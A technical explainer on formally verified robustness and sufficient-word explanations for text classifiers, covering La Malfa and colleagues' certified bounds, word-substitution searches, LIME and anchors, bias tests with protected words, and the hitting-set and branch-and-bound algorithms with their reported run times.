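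An attack can help separate these explanations because it does not depend on how tight the proof is. La Malfa and colleagues' only comparison of the tree search across dimensions shows a slight opposite trend, although they state that the search confirms the original one. On NEWS, going from 50 to 100 dimensions with GloVe lowered the share of exploitable words from 34.0 to 29.1 per cent and raised the average distance of successful replacements from 0.405 to 0.442. With the Twitter version, the share fell from 30.6 to 27.7 per cent. When two, three or four words could change, the success rate per choice of words was lower at 100 dimensions in five of six comparisons.

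This comparison is inconclusive because the lower bounds fall most steeply between 5 and 50 dimensions, where no search results exist. On NEWS, the lower bounds barely changed between 50 and 100 dimensions either. Running the same search on the 5- and 10-dimensional classifiers would test this directly. Until then, the small bounds at high dimensions show that the method could prove little there, but not necessarily that the classifiers are fragile.

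### Early words in LSTMs

On NEWS and AG News, the certified radius for LSTMs was smallest for the first words of a text and tended to grow towards the end. Convolutional networks showed no such pattern. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the LSTM pattern to the network's structure, in which the first word affects every later step, so the network can amplify a change to that word.

The verifier could produce the same pattern, because its bounds loosen with each step and a change to the first word passes through the most steps. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) introduced a tighter verifier called PROVER. It reports smaller certified radii for early parts of the input with both versions of PROVER and with POPQORN, the tool La Malfa and colleagues used. PROVER certified larger radii than POPQORN at every position, so at least some of the apparent weakness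 came from POPQORN.

The effect could also be real. Ko and colleagues found smaller radii for the early points of handwritten digits, where each point was recorded relative to the one before. Moving an early point therefore shifts the rest of the digit, so it makes sense for the class to depend more on early points. Changing an early word in a sentence doesn't shift the later words in this way, and an opening word such as "the" often matters little. Comparing the search's success rate at early and late positions would show whether LSTMs are easier to mislead at the start.

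### When a change of class is correct

The success rates count every change of class, whether or not the new class is wrong. In one AG News text about sport, replacing "championship" with "wrestling" changed the class to world news, which is a mistake because wrestling is still a sport. In the SST review "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", the search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the class changed from negative to positive. Those replacements change the review's meaning, so the original class no longer shows whether the new one is right. Someone has to read the new text to decide. "Positive" may well be wrong, since the text still sounds lukewarm at best.

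Such cases are to be expected with GloVe, because it places "good" and "bad" close together and the grammar filter lets one replace the other. A classifier that correctly labels "the movie was good" positive and "the movie was bad" negative must have a decision boundary between the two words. Its maximal safe radius must then be smaller than the distance between them, so the small radius in this case results from classifying the sentences correctly.

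The 81.1 per cent figure for SST is therefore not an error rate. La Malfa and colleagues discuss individual examples but do not count how many altered texts kept their meaning. They acknowledge that distance alone, in embeddings such as GloVe, does not capture how relevant a change is.

### Counter-fitted embeddings

One remedy is to move the words. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusted existing embeddings with lists of 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs. They measured the distance *D* between two words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. Their method minimises the sum of three penalties:

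- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − *D*), which pushes them apart until they are at least at right angles;
- for each pair of synonyms, *D*, which pulls them together;
- for each pair of words that were neighbours originally, max(0, *D*_new − *D*_old), which keeps them from drifting apart.

Before the adjustment, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The rank correlation between GloVe's similarities and human judgements rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

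La Malfa and colleagues repeated their AG News measurements with counter-fitted embeddings. For a single changed word, the average L-infinity bound with Keras rose from 0.072 to 0.145 at 5 dimensions and from 0.026 to 0.088 at 10, but only from 0.011 to 0.015 at 100. Accuracy with Keras also improved, for example from 69 to 75 per cent at 50 dimensions. The results for GloVe were mixed. At 50 dimensions, the bound barely changed for the standard version (0.040 and 0.043) but fell from 0.050 to 0.033 for the Twitter version.

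These radii are hard to compare because counter-fitting changes both the distances between words and the classifier trained on the word vectors. The number of synonyms inside each radius would be more informative. Sun and Ruan avoided the problem in TextVerifier by using counter-fitted vectors only to list synonyms, and then counting changed words.

### Saliency maps and LIME

La Malfa and colleagues also used the lower bounds to show which words matter to a prediction. They computed the bound for each word separately and treated words with small bounds as important, because a slight change to such a word might alter the predicted class. A saliency map colours each word in a text by this kind of score.

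They compared their maps with those of LIME, a widely used method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME needs no access to a network's weights. It deletes random sets of words from the text, runs the classifier on the shortened copies, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its importance. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.

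LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, write the weight of a copy that lacks a share *t* of the distinct words as

exp(−(1 − √(1 − *t*))² / (2ν²))

where the bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default. A copy that lacks half the words has a weight of about 0.5. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, given enough copies, LIME produces sensible coefficients for linear models and simple decision trees. They also found that the bandwidth can affect the answer. In one review, the coefficient of "came" was negative for ν near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they knew of no principled way to choose the value.

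On a positive IMDB review, the certified bound marked "many" as important but LIME did not. La Malfa and colleagues checked this with the tree search and found that replacing "many" with "worst" made the review negative. In a NEWS text about health, their method marked a colon that LIME did not.

La Malfa and colleagues present the disagreement as an advantage of their method, because the bounds hold for the real network's curved decision boundary, whereas LIME fits a linear approximation. But the check with "worst" does not show that LIME was mistaken. LIME estimates what happens when "many" is removed, not when another word replaces it. The review may well stay positive without "many" and still become negative once "worst" is added, which would be a reasonable response to a strongly negative word. A fairer check would also put "worst" in place of words that neither method marked. If the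 class changed there too, we would learn more about "worst" than about "many".

The bounds are an imperfect measure of a word's importance. In an LSTM, the first words may look important partly because the verifier is less precise for them. Each score also covers only one word with all the others fixed, so the scores cannot identify a group of words that would be enough to keep the prediction the same if the rest of the text changed.

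## Which words are enough to guarantee a prediction?

The 2020 method starts from a choice of words that may change and computes how far they can move without changing the prediction. In their 2021 paper, La Malfa and colleagues instead set limits on how far each word may move, then looked for a robust explanation, which is a set of words that, if left unchanged, keeps the prediction the same however the other words move within those limits.

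### Robust and optimal explanations

Write *F* for the set of all words in a text *t*, counting a repeated word once for each position, and *E* for the words held fixed. Every word *w* has its own perturbation set B(*w*), the region of embedding space in which its vector may move. Holding *E* fixed leaves these altered texts:

B_*E*(*t*) = all *x′* with *x′_w* = *x_w* for every *w* in *E*, and *x′_w* in B(*w*) for every other word

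Let *M*(*x*) be the class that the network predicts for the embedded text *x*. Then *E* is a robust explanation if

for every *x′* in B_*E*(*t*): *M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*)

The whole text always passes this test, because nothing is left to vary. Adding a word to a robust explanation also keeps it robust, since fewer altered texts remain. To obtain something informative, La Malfa and colleagues give each word a positive cost C(*w*) and look for the cheapest set that passes:

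*E*\* = a robust *E* with the lowest total cost Σ C(*w*) over the words *w* in *E*

An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest cost. If all words have the same cost, it is one with the fewest words. Several sets of words may tie for the lowest cost.

### Balls and boxes

La Malfa and colleagues define two kinds of perturbation set. The first is the ball from the earlier 2020 work, which contains all vectors within a distance ε of the word's vector. That work used one radius to limit the joint movement of all the chosen words, whereas here each word has its own ball. The two approaches are equivalent for the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any component.

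The second kind is the nearest-neighbour box, the smallest box that contains the vectors of the *k* words closest to *w*. Each side runs from the lowest to the highest value of one component among those vectors.

In the earlier two-dimensional example with "good", the score was 3*u* − *v* − 0.6 and the certified ball had an L-infinity radius of 0.3, too small to reach "tolerable". The box around "good" at (0.8, 0.6) and its two closest words, "fine" at (0.6, 0.7) and "tolerable" at (0.45, 0.5), runs from 0.45 to 0.8 in *u* and from 0.5 to 0.7 in *v*. The score is lowest at the corner (0.45, 0.7), where it is 1.35 − 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.05. This is above zero, so the whole box is safe and the certificate covers "tolerable". The box can include "tolerable" when the ball can't because it extends only in the directions where the neighbours are. Adding "odd" at (0.4, 0.9) would stretch the box to a point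 where the class changes.

No word lies at the corner (0.45, 0.7), so a box, like a ball, contains points that match no text. The proof has to hold for the whole box, including these points. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), which applies the Oxford definition to images, describes the box perturbations as discrete, but only the *k* words are discrete. A tighter shape around the same words would contain fewer points that match no text, but verifiers handle boxes faster.

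La Malfa and colleagues used boxes for most of their experiments, partly because they found *k* easier to interpret than ε. With *k* = 15, the guarantee covers at least the 15 closest words. The box is smaller for a word in a crowded part of the embedding than for an isolated word, so the size of the change covered varies between words.

### A three-word example

Suppose a network gives the text "truly wonderful film" a score of 2.0 and predicts "positive" whenever the score is above zero. Within their boxes, "truly" can lower the score by at most 0.3, "wonderful" by 1.8 and "film" by 0.4. Suppose also that these drops simply add up. A set of words is then robust if the drops of the words left free sum to less than 2.0.

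| Words held fixed | Largest total drop | Lowest score | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | −0.5 | no |
| truly | 2.2 | −0.2 | no |
| film | 2.1 | −0.1 | no |
| wonderful | 0.7 | 1.3 | yes |
| truly, film | 1.8 | 0.2 | yes |
| truly, wonderful | 0.4 | 1.6 | yes |
| wonderful, film | 0.3 | 1.7 | yes |
| all three | 0 | 2.0 | yes |

The smallest robust explanation is {wonderful}. Replacing a single word cannot change the class, since even replacing "wonderful" lowers the score by only 1.8. A method that frees one word at a time would therefore label all three words safe, even though replacing "wonderful" and "film" together can change the class.

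"Wonderful" is enough to guarantee the prediction but isn't necessary, because the set {truly, film} is robust too, although neither word expresses much of an opinion about the film. That set would become the optimal explanation if "wonderful" had a cost of 3 and the other words a cost of 1 each.

In a real network, the drops do not simply add up, because the effect of one word depends on the others, so a verifier has to check each candidate set separately. The next section describes how La Malfa and colleagues reduced the number of checks.

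### The background in logic

The idea of a sufficient set of features is older than its use for text. In logic, an implicant of a formula is a list of conditions that together make the formula true. It is a prime implicant if dropping any condition would leave a list that is no longer enough. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate this with a classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of the following: a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not good. Two prime implicants fit him, "passed the exam and applied before" and "passed the exam and has work experience". Darwiche and Hirth call each of them a sufficient reason for his admission.

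Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, brought the same idea to neural networks. Abduction means reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it. Here, the observation is the prediction *ŷ*, the background knowledge is a set of constraints 𝒩 that describes the network exactly, and the possible assumptions are statements such as "feature 3 has the value 0.7". An abductive explanation is a smallest or cheapest set *C*\* of these statements with

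*C*\* and 𝒩 together imply *ŷ*

La Malfa and colleagues also add the constraint *B* that every word stays inside its perturbation set. An optimal robust explanation is then a minimum-cost *C*\* that implies the formula "if *B* and 𝒩 hold, then *ŷ*". They prove that it is always a prime implicant of this formula. This follows because every word has a positive cost. If the set stayed robust after dropping a word, the smaller set would have a lower cost, and the original would not have been optimal.

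A prime implicant is not always the smallest explanation. In the example, {truly, film} is a prime implicant because neither word can be dropped, but it is not the smallest. Later papers use the terms differently, so "optimal" can be misleading. Wu and colleagues and *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) call an explanation optimal if no feature can be dropped from it, so {truly, film} would qualify. *FAME* (2026) uses "minimum" for an explanation with the fewest features.

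On a dataset of 16 votes by members of the US Congress, Ignatiev and colleagues found that explanations from which nothing could be dropped contained 4.56 votes on average, while the smallest explanations contained 3.46. The relative difference was smaller on most of their other datasets. But finding a smallest explanation is much harder in theory, because it may require exponentially many checks. A program can find an explanation from which nothing can be dropped by trying to remove each feature once.

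Dropping features one at a time can also give odd explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for images of handwritten digits, starting at the top left, and were left with the bottom part of the image. They acknowledge that this explanation is logically correct but gives a user little idea why the network chose that digit. Dropping the features in other orders gave other explanations of the same prediction.

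### Why the changes need a limit

Ignatiev and colleagues placed no limit on how much the free features may change. Their guarantee is therefore stronger, since it applies to every input that shares the fixed features. This can make the explanations very long. For small networks that distinguished two digits, the explanations contained 64 per cent of the pixels on average. On a table with 14 features per row, the explanation for one row contained a single feature, but others contained all 14.

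Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give a compact example. A classifier with three numerical inputs outputs 1 if

0 < *x₁* < 2 and 4*x₁* ≥ *x₂* + *x₃*

and outputs 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1) the answer is 1. Without a limit, the only explanation is the whole input, because any free input can break one of the conditions by becoming large enough. Now require that the absolute changes add up to at most 1. If *x₁* stays at 1, then *x₂* + *x₃* can reach at most 3, which is less than 4*x₁* = 4, so the answer cannot change. The explanation shrinks from three inputs to *x₁* alone.

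Unlimited changes are hard to handle with word vectors, because even a short text has many components and each can move a long way. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of the film review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". When each word can move within a ball of radius ε, the smallest robust explanation at ε = 0.1 is the whole review. Increasing ε only adds more altered texts, so no shorter explanation can become robust. No nine of the ten words are enough, so moving any one word by at most 0.1, even "of" or "the", can change the prediction. This shows that the network is fragile around this review, but not which words matter most.

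A limit can also be so tight that the whole text is already robust within the perturbation set. The smallest explanation is then empty, and Wu and colleagues note that a larger ε is needed to learn anything. In the three-word example, suppose the drops grow in proportion to the width of the boxes. With boxes half as wide, the drops total 1.25 and no word has to stay fixed. At the original width one word must stay fixed, at four times the width two must, and at seven times all three must. The length of an explanation therefore depends on ε or *k* as well as on the network, and lengths are comparable only at the same setting.

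Huang and Marques-Silva call such explanations "distance-restricted", and later papers use the name too. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the idea as giving up global validity for a local guarantee that existing robustness tools can compute. For text, {wonderful} guarantees the prediction only when "wonderful" is at that position and the other words stay within their boxes, not for every text containing "wonderful".

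The guarantee also assumes a fixed number of words. Words may be replaced but not inserted, so it does not cover "hardly a truly wonderful film". *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows why this restriction matters. When all inputs have the same length, the whole input is always a sufficient explanation. But when an explanation is a passage that may occur inside longer texts, even the whole input may not be sufficient. For example, "great" is positive and "not great" is negative, so the complete text "great" does not guarantee a positive label for every text that contains it. The paper proves that sufficient explanations exist for all inputs exactly when no input is contained in another with a different label.

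In SST-2, a two-class version of the film-review dataset, 21 per cent of the 66,973 items are contained in an item with the opposite label. This share is high partly because the dataset includes phrases cut from its own sentences. Any classifier that reproduces those labels will give opposite predictions for such an item and the longer one that contains it, however good the explanation method is.

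### Requiring and forbidding words

La Malfa and colleagues also let the user require certain words in an explanation (an include constraint) or forbid others (an exclude constraint). An include constraint can always be met, because adding words to a robust explanation leaves it robust, but an exclude constraint may be impossible to meet. In the example, excluding "wonderful" leaves {truly, film}, which is robust, but excluding "film" as well leaves at most {truly}, which is not.

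To exclude certain words, a program can give each forbidden word a cost higher than the total cost of all the permitted words. The lowest-cost explanation then contains a forbidden word only if every possible explanation does.

### When a decision depends on protected words

Exclude constraints can be used to test for one kind of bias. Protected features are those that should play no part in a decision, and Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only those features would change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.

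Their example is a classifier that admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His two sufficient reasons are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich hometown". Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased, even though changing either protected feature alone would not change the result. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. One of her sufficient reasons, "good grades and passed the exam", contains no protected feature, so the decision about her is unbiased even though the classifier is biased.

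La Malfa and colleagues adapt this to text, where the protected words might be the names of a film's director and actors. A decision is biased with respect to a perturbation set if changing only the protected words, within that set, can change the class. Their proposition is that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word.

The proof takes two steps. Let *U* be the set of all unprotected words.

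1. Suppose no robust explanation avoids the protected words. *U* avoids them, so *U* is not robust. There must then be an altered text that agrees with the original on all of *U* and has a different class. Only protected words differ in it, so the decision is biased.
2. Suppose some robust explanation *E* does avoid the protected words. All its words then belong to *U*. Holding more words fixed keeps an explanation robust, so *U* is robust as well. Changing only protected words therefore cannot change the class, and the decision is unbiased.

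The proof also shows that checking whether *U* is robust is enough to detect bias. This takes a single verifier query and no search for explanations, which helps because a decision can have exponentially many reasons, too many to list, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out. If the decision is unbiased, the search is still useful because it finds a short explanation without the protected words.

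In the three-word example, if "wonderful" is the only protected word, the decision is unbiased because changing that word can lower the score by at most 1.8. If "wonderful" and "film" are both protected, changing them can lower the score by 2.2, so the decision is biased. Whether the decision counts as biased also depends on the perturbation set. With boxes half as wide, the drop for both words would be 1.1 and the same decision would count as unbiased.

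La Malfa and colleagues report several biased decisions. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", every robust explanation at ε = 0.05 had to include "Derrida". For two film reviews, they used boxes and protected proper names, with *k* = 27 for a review of an Austin Powers film and *k* = 375 for one that names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor.

These results show that the networks are sensitive to changes at the positions of the names, but not necessarily that they treat one name differently from another. The embeddings were trained on sentiment, so the 375 closest words to a name may not be names. If the box around "Salma" contained "dreadful", a change of class could be correct because the review would have changed too. The class could also change at a point in the box that matches no word. A more precise test would replace each name only with other names.

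Some verifiers cannot always determine whether altering a feature can change the predicted class. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handles this by keeping in the explanation both the features that can change the class and those whose effect is unknown. The explanation is still robust but may be longer than necessary. A protected word could therefore appear in it only because the verifier could not determine the word's effect, so a finding of bias requires an actual altered input that the model classifies differently.

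### Anchors

The best-known method for finding sufficient words works with probabilities instead of proofs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a set of words whose presence almost always leads to the same prediction. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is {not, bad}. To test a candidate *A*, the method keeps its words, draws random replacements for the others and runs the classifier on the results. In the original version, a replacement has the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and similar words are more likely to be chosen. Let *D* be the resulting distribution of altered texts *z*. Two quantities describe an anchor:

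precision(*A*) = the probability that *M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*), for *z* drawn from *D* with the words of *A* kept

coverage(*A*) = the probability that a text drawn from *D* contains the words of *A*

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer anchors with high coverage, which apply to more texts. They estimate precision from samples, so even the 0.95 threshold is met only with high probability.

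The published software differs from this description. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that by default it gives each word outside the anchor a 50% chance of being replaced by the placeholder "UNK". They also measure coverage differently, as the share of real documents that contain the anchor. For a positive restaurant review, the method returned the anchor {great, not, bad, fine}, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

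A robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 if *D* produces only texts inside the perturbation set. Every sample that keeps the words of *E* then belongs to B_*E*(*t*), where the proof rules out a change of class. If *D* can also produce replacements from outside the boxes, the proof does not cover them and the precision may be lower.

High precision does not imply robustness, because it allows exceptions. In the three-word example, suppose that each free word lowers the score by a random amount, with every value between zero and its maximum equally likely. If only "film" stays fixed, the class changes when "truly" and "wonderful" together lower the score by at least 2.0 of a possible 2.1. This happens about 0.9 per cent of the time, so {film} has a precision of 99.1 per cent and meets the definition of an anchor. It is still not robust, because some allowed changes to the free words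 change the class, and someone who looks for the worst case can find them.

There can be many exceptions. If the 3.5 billion possible texts from the first section's example are all equally likely, a precision of 0.95 allows 174 million of them to get a different class. Even a precision of exactly 1 would not prove that the prediction holds for a perturbation set that contains texts *D* never produces. For instance, testing an anchor only with "UNK" replacements gives little evidence about synonym replacements.

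La Malfa and colleagues also give coverage as a reason to minimise the length of explanations. If one set of words contains another, the smaller set has at least as much coverage, since every text that includes the larger set also includes the smaller. But this argument holds only when one set contains the other. A rare name may well occur in fewer texts than "the" and "film" together, so the shortest explanation is not always the one that applies most widely.

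With include constraints, one can combine the two approaches by searching for the smallest robust explanation that contains an anchor's words. Starting from the anchor {film}, the search adds either "truly" or "wonderful". Both results are one word longer than the best explanation, {wonderful}, because the search has to keep "film".

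## How are guaranteed explanations computed, and what did the tests find?

A 25-word text has 2^25 (about 34 million) subsets of words, too many for a verifier to check one by one. La Malfa and colleagues adapted two algorithms that find an optimal robust explanation after checking only some of the subsets.

### Hitting sets

One of the algorithms, from Ignatiev and colleagues, uses failed checks. When the verifier finds an altered text that changes the class, every robust explanation must contain at least one of the altered words. Otherwise, the altered text would keep all the words the explanation fixes, and the explanation would falsely guarantee that the text's class is unchanged.

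A hitting set is a set that shares at least one word with every set in a collection. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It computes the cheapest set of words *E* that hits every set *I* collected so far.
2. It asks the verifier whether *E* is robust.
3. If so, it returns *E*. If not, it adds the set of words changed in the counterexample to the collection.

The table shows how this works for "truly wonderful film". The score starts at 2.0, and the three words can lower it by 0.3, 1.8 and 0.4.

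| Round | Sets to hit | Words held fixed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | changing "wonderful" and "film" gives −0.2 |
| 2 | {wonderful, film} | film | changing "truly" and "wonderful" gives −0.1 |
| 3 | {wonderful, film}, {truly, wonderful} | wonderful | robust, lowest score 1.3 |

In round 2, "wonderful" and "film" cost the same, so the algorithm could have chosen either. Choosing "wonderful" would have saved a round.

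Every robust explanation hits all the collected sets, so none can have a lower objective value than the minimum hitting set. If that hitting set passes the check, it is therefore an optimal robust explanation.

The two counterexamples in the table are also as small as possible, since changing only one of the words in either would not change the class. A minimal set of words whose change is enough to alter the prediction is called a contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that robust and contrastive explanations determine each other, even when the changes are limited. Here, the minimal sets that share a word with both {wonderful, film} and {truly, wonderful} are {wonderful} and {truly, film}, which are the only two robust explanations from which no word can be dropped. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses this relationship to list both kinds of explanation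 for images and to score each feature's importance from the lists.

### Why sparse counterexamples help

A counterexample that changes fewer words rules out more candidates. In a 25-word text, a counterexample that changes all 25 words rules out only the empty set, because every other set contains at least one of them. One that changes two words rules out every set that contains neither, which is 2^23 sets, or a quarter of the total. One that changes a single word rules out half of all sets and proves that every robust explanation includes that word.

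A verifier returns any counterexample it finds, even one that changes many words. La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish when the perturbation sets were large, so they added a search for sparse attacks. The search picks some of the free words and moves their vectors in the direction that raises the network's error. If the class changes, it tries again with fewer words. Every successful attack is a counterexample, so the collected sets stay valid. Running the network also takes much less computation than attempting a proof.

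### Branch and bound

The other algorithm, which Isil Dillig and colleagues published in 2012 for logical formulas, searches for the words that may vary instead of the words to hold fixed. It looks for the set of words with the highest total cost that can all vary at once without changing the class. The remaining words form an optimal robust explanation, called a minimum satisfying assignment in logic.

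The algorithm takes one word at a time and splits the search into two branches, one where the word may vary and one where it stays fixed. It abandons a branch as soon as the remaining words could not improve on the best set found so far.

A step called shrink shortens the search further. After the algorithm frees a word, shrink tests each remaining candidate together with the words already free, and discards the candidate if the class could change. Discarding it cannot lose a better solution, because freeing more words never restores robustness.

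In the three-word example, suppose the algorithm starts by freeing "wonderful", which is safe because the score stays above zero. The shrink step then discards both "truly" and "film", because also freeing either one could lower the score by more than 2.0. The best set so far has one word. In the other branch, "wonderful" stays fixed and two candidates remain, so a larger set is still possible. Freeing "truly" and then "film" lowers the score by only 0.7, which gives a set of two words. No remaining branch can give a larger set, so the explanation is again {wonderful}. The search takes six checks, compared with three for hitting sets, but the order of the words affects both counts.

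### Networks and texts

Both algorithms rely on a verifier that returns a counterexample whenever a check fails. La Malfa and colleagues used Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, but it needed a lot of memory for convolutional networks. Neurify handled those more efficiently.

The tests used 40 texts from each of three datasets: SST and IMDB, which contain film reviews, and a set of Twitter posts labelled as positive or negative. The samples contained equal numbers of positive and negative texts. They were chosen to include strongly worded texts and difficult ones, such as those with double negations, so percentages from these samples may not hold for ordinary reviews.

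The networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, and their accuracy ranged from 69 to 89 per cent. None was an LSTM. The longest inputs were IMDB reviews cut to 100 words. Each word was represented by a vector with only five dimensions, so the largest input was 500 numbers. La Malfa and colleagues chose five dimensions as the best compromise between accuracy and what they could prove.

### Run times

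The table gives the run times in seconds when each word could move within a ball of radius ε.

| ε | Words in the explanation | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8.08 ± 7.9 | 63.70 ± 63.69 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176.22 ± 175.92 | 339.96 ± 334.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 | 3,563.4 ± 3,535.84 |

Increasing the radius tenfold made branch and bound about 300 times slower and hitting sets about 56 times slower. Larger balls make each check harder and tend to require longer explanations.

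The figures look like midpoints of ranges rather than averages with standard deviations. If so, the three explanation lengths would range from 0 to 10, 1 to 10 and 5 to 10 words, where 10 words is the whole text the network reads. At a radius of 0.1, branch and bound would have taken between 0.6 seconds and 85 minutes, and hitting sets between 28 seconds and 118 minutes. The 118-minute maximum is just under the two-hour limit that La Malfa and colleagues set in a related comparison, which also suggests that the table leaves out runs that did not finish.

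That comparison covers five short texts and shows the effect of the sparse attacks. The times are in seconds.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | With sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 | 8.67 | 47.56 |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 | 10.49 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 79.2 | 0.79 |
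| "so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!!" | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 1,520.80 | 0.44 |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 159.11 | 930.83 |

The attacks made the hitting-set method about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. Branch and bound was fastest on three texts, sometimes by a factor of more than a thousand, but on the last text it was almost six times slower than hitting sets with attacks. La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to illustrate the benefit of the attacks, so the texts may not be typical. The results still suggest running both algorithms in parallel and taking whichever answer comes first.

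Some searches failed at certain radii, which was another reason La Malfa and colleagues used nearest-neighbour boxes in most of their other tests.

### Explanations of mistakes and biased decisions

Networks that were more accurate or processed more of the text tended to give explanations that made sense to a reader. Explanations for weaker networks sometimes included words such as "film" and "and". La Malfa and colleagues show this through examples but do not measure it. A robust explanation describes what the network relies on, so an odd explanation may correctly describe a poor classifier.

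La Malfa and colleagues suggest using explanations to investigate errors. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. They concluded from the explanation that the network had missed the double negation in "not" and "dreadful" and had treated "not" as a sign of a negative review. That is plausible, but a robust explanation only proves that certain words are enough to guarantee the prediction. It does not show how the network combines them. Testing the network on other reviews with the same construction would be a better check.

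Another network labelled the cheerful tweet "Morning!! Beautiful isn't it! What you got planned for today?" as negative. La Malfa and colleagues attribute both errors to oversensitivity to strongly positive or negative words.

The biased decisions, in which every robust explanation included a name, came from networks that read only ten words. The review that names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor calls the film "masterful" only near the end. Its first ten words stop at about "Frida", the film's title, and contain little besides names and job titles, so the network had hardly anything else to base its prediction on. Another input, "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", also ends before any clear opinion, and its explanation contained seven of its ten words. Networks that read whole reviews might therefore depend less on names.

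The Hayek result also depended on unusually large boxes, built from the 375 nearest words, while most other tests used 15 or 25.

### Are anchors robust?

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether anchors, the sets of words that almost always preserve a prediction in random samples, are robust explanations. They computed anchors for SST and Twitter texts with the standard settings, in which a language model proposes replacement words. They then checked each anchor with a verifier, using boxes that covered the 15 nearest words for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones.

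| Network | Dataset | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

There were 40 texts, so 12.5 per cent is five anchors. La Malfa and colleagues had expected better results, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements used to estimate precision. They acknowledge that anchors were never meant to give this kind of guarantee.

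Part of the difference arises because the verifier searches for the worst case. If an anchor has three words and the text has 25, the verifier can move the other 22 at once, each in its most damaging direction.

Some counterexamples may also lie at points in the boxes that match no word. La Malfa and colleagues do not report how many correspond to actual texts, so the low percentages do not show how often a real substitution would break an anchor. Searching only the 15 or 25 nearest words could measure this.

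For several reviews, La Malfa and colleagues used include constraints to extend an anchor that had failed the check until it was robust.

### Shrinking the network

Later researchers made provable explanations work on much larger networks, but mostly for images. They usually looked for an explanation from which no single feature can be dropped, rather than the smallest one. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes finding such an explanation as about as hard as deciding adversarial robustness, setting aside the number of features, so faster verifiers directly make explanations faster to compute.

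Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduced the computation needed for each check by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge neurons that give similar outputs over the region being checked, such as several whose outputs all stay close to 1. The smaller network produces a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. Any set of features proved sufficient using these ranges is therefore sufficient for the original network too.

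The ranges may be too wide to show whether a set of inputs is sufficient. In a simplified example with three inputs, Bassan and colleagues hold inputs 2 and 3 fixed. In the smaller network, the predicted class then scores between 31 and 59 and its rival between 12 and 28, so the two inputs are sufficient. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges become 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the check fails. Splitting some of the merged neurons again narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that input 3 is sufficient by itself.

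The algorithm starts with 10 per cent of the original neurons. When a check fails, it runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the failure came from the merging, so the algorithm adds another 10 per cent of the neurons and tries again.

Judging by their layer sizes, the networks had about 400,000 parameters for MNIST digits, 600,000 for traffic signs and 4.2 million for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds for the digits, from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for the traffic signs and from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for the photographs. An explanation for a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average, for colour changes of at most 0.01.

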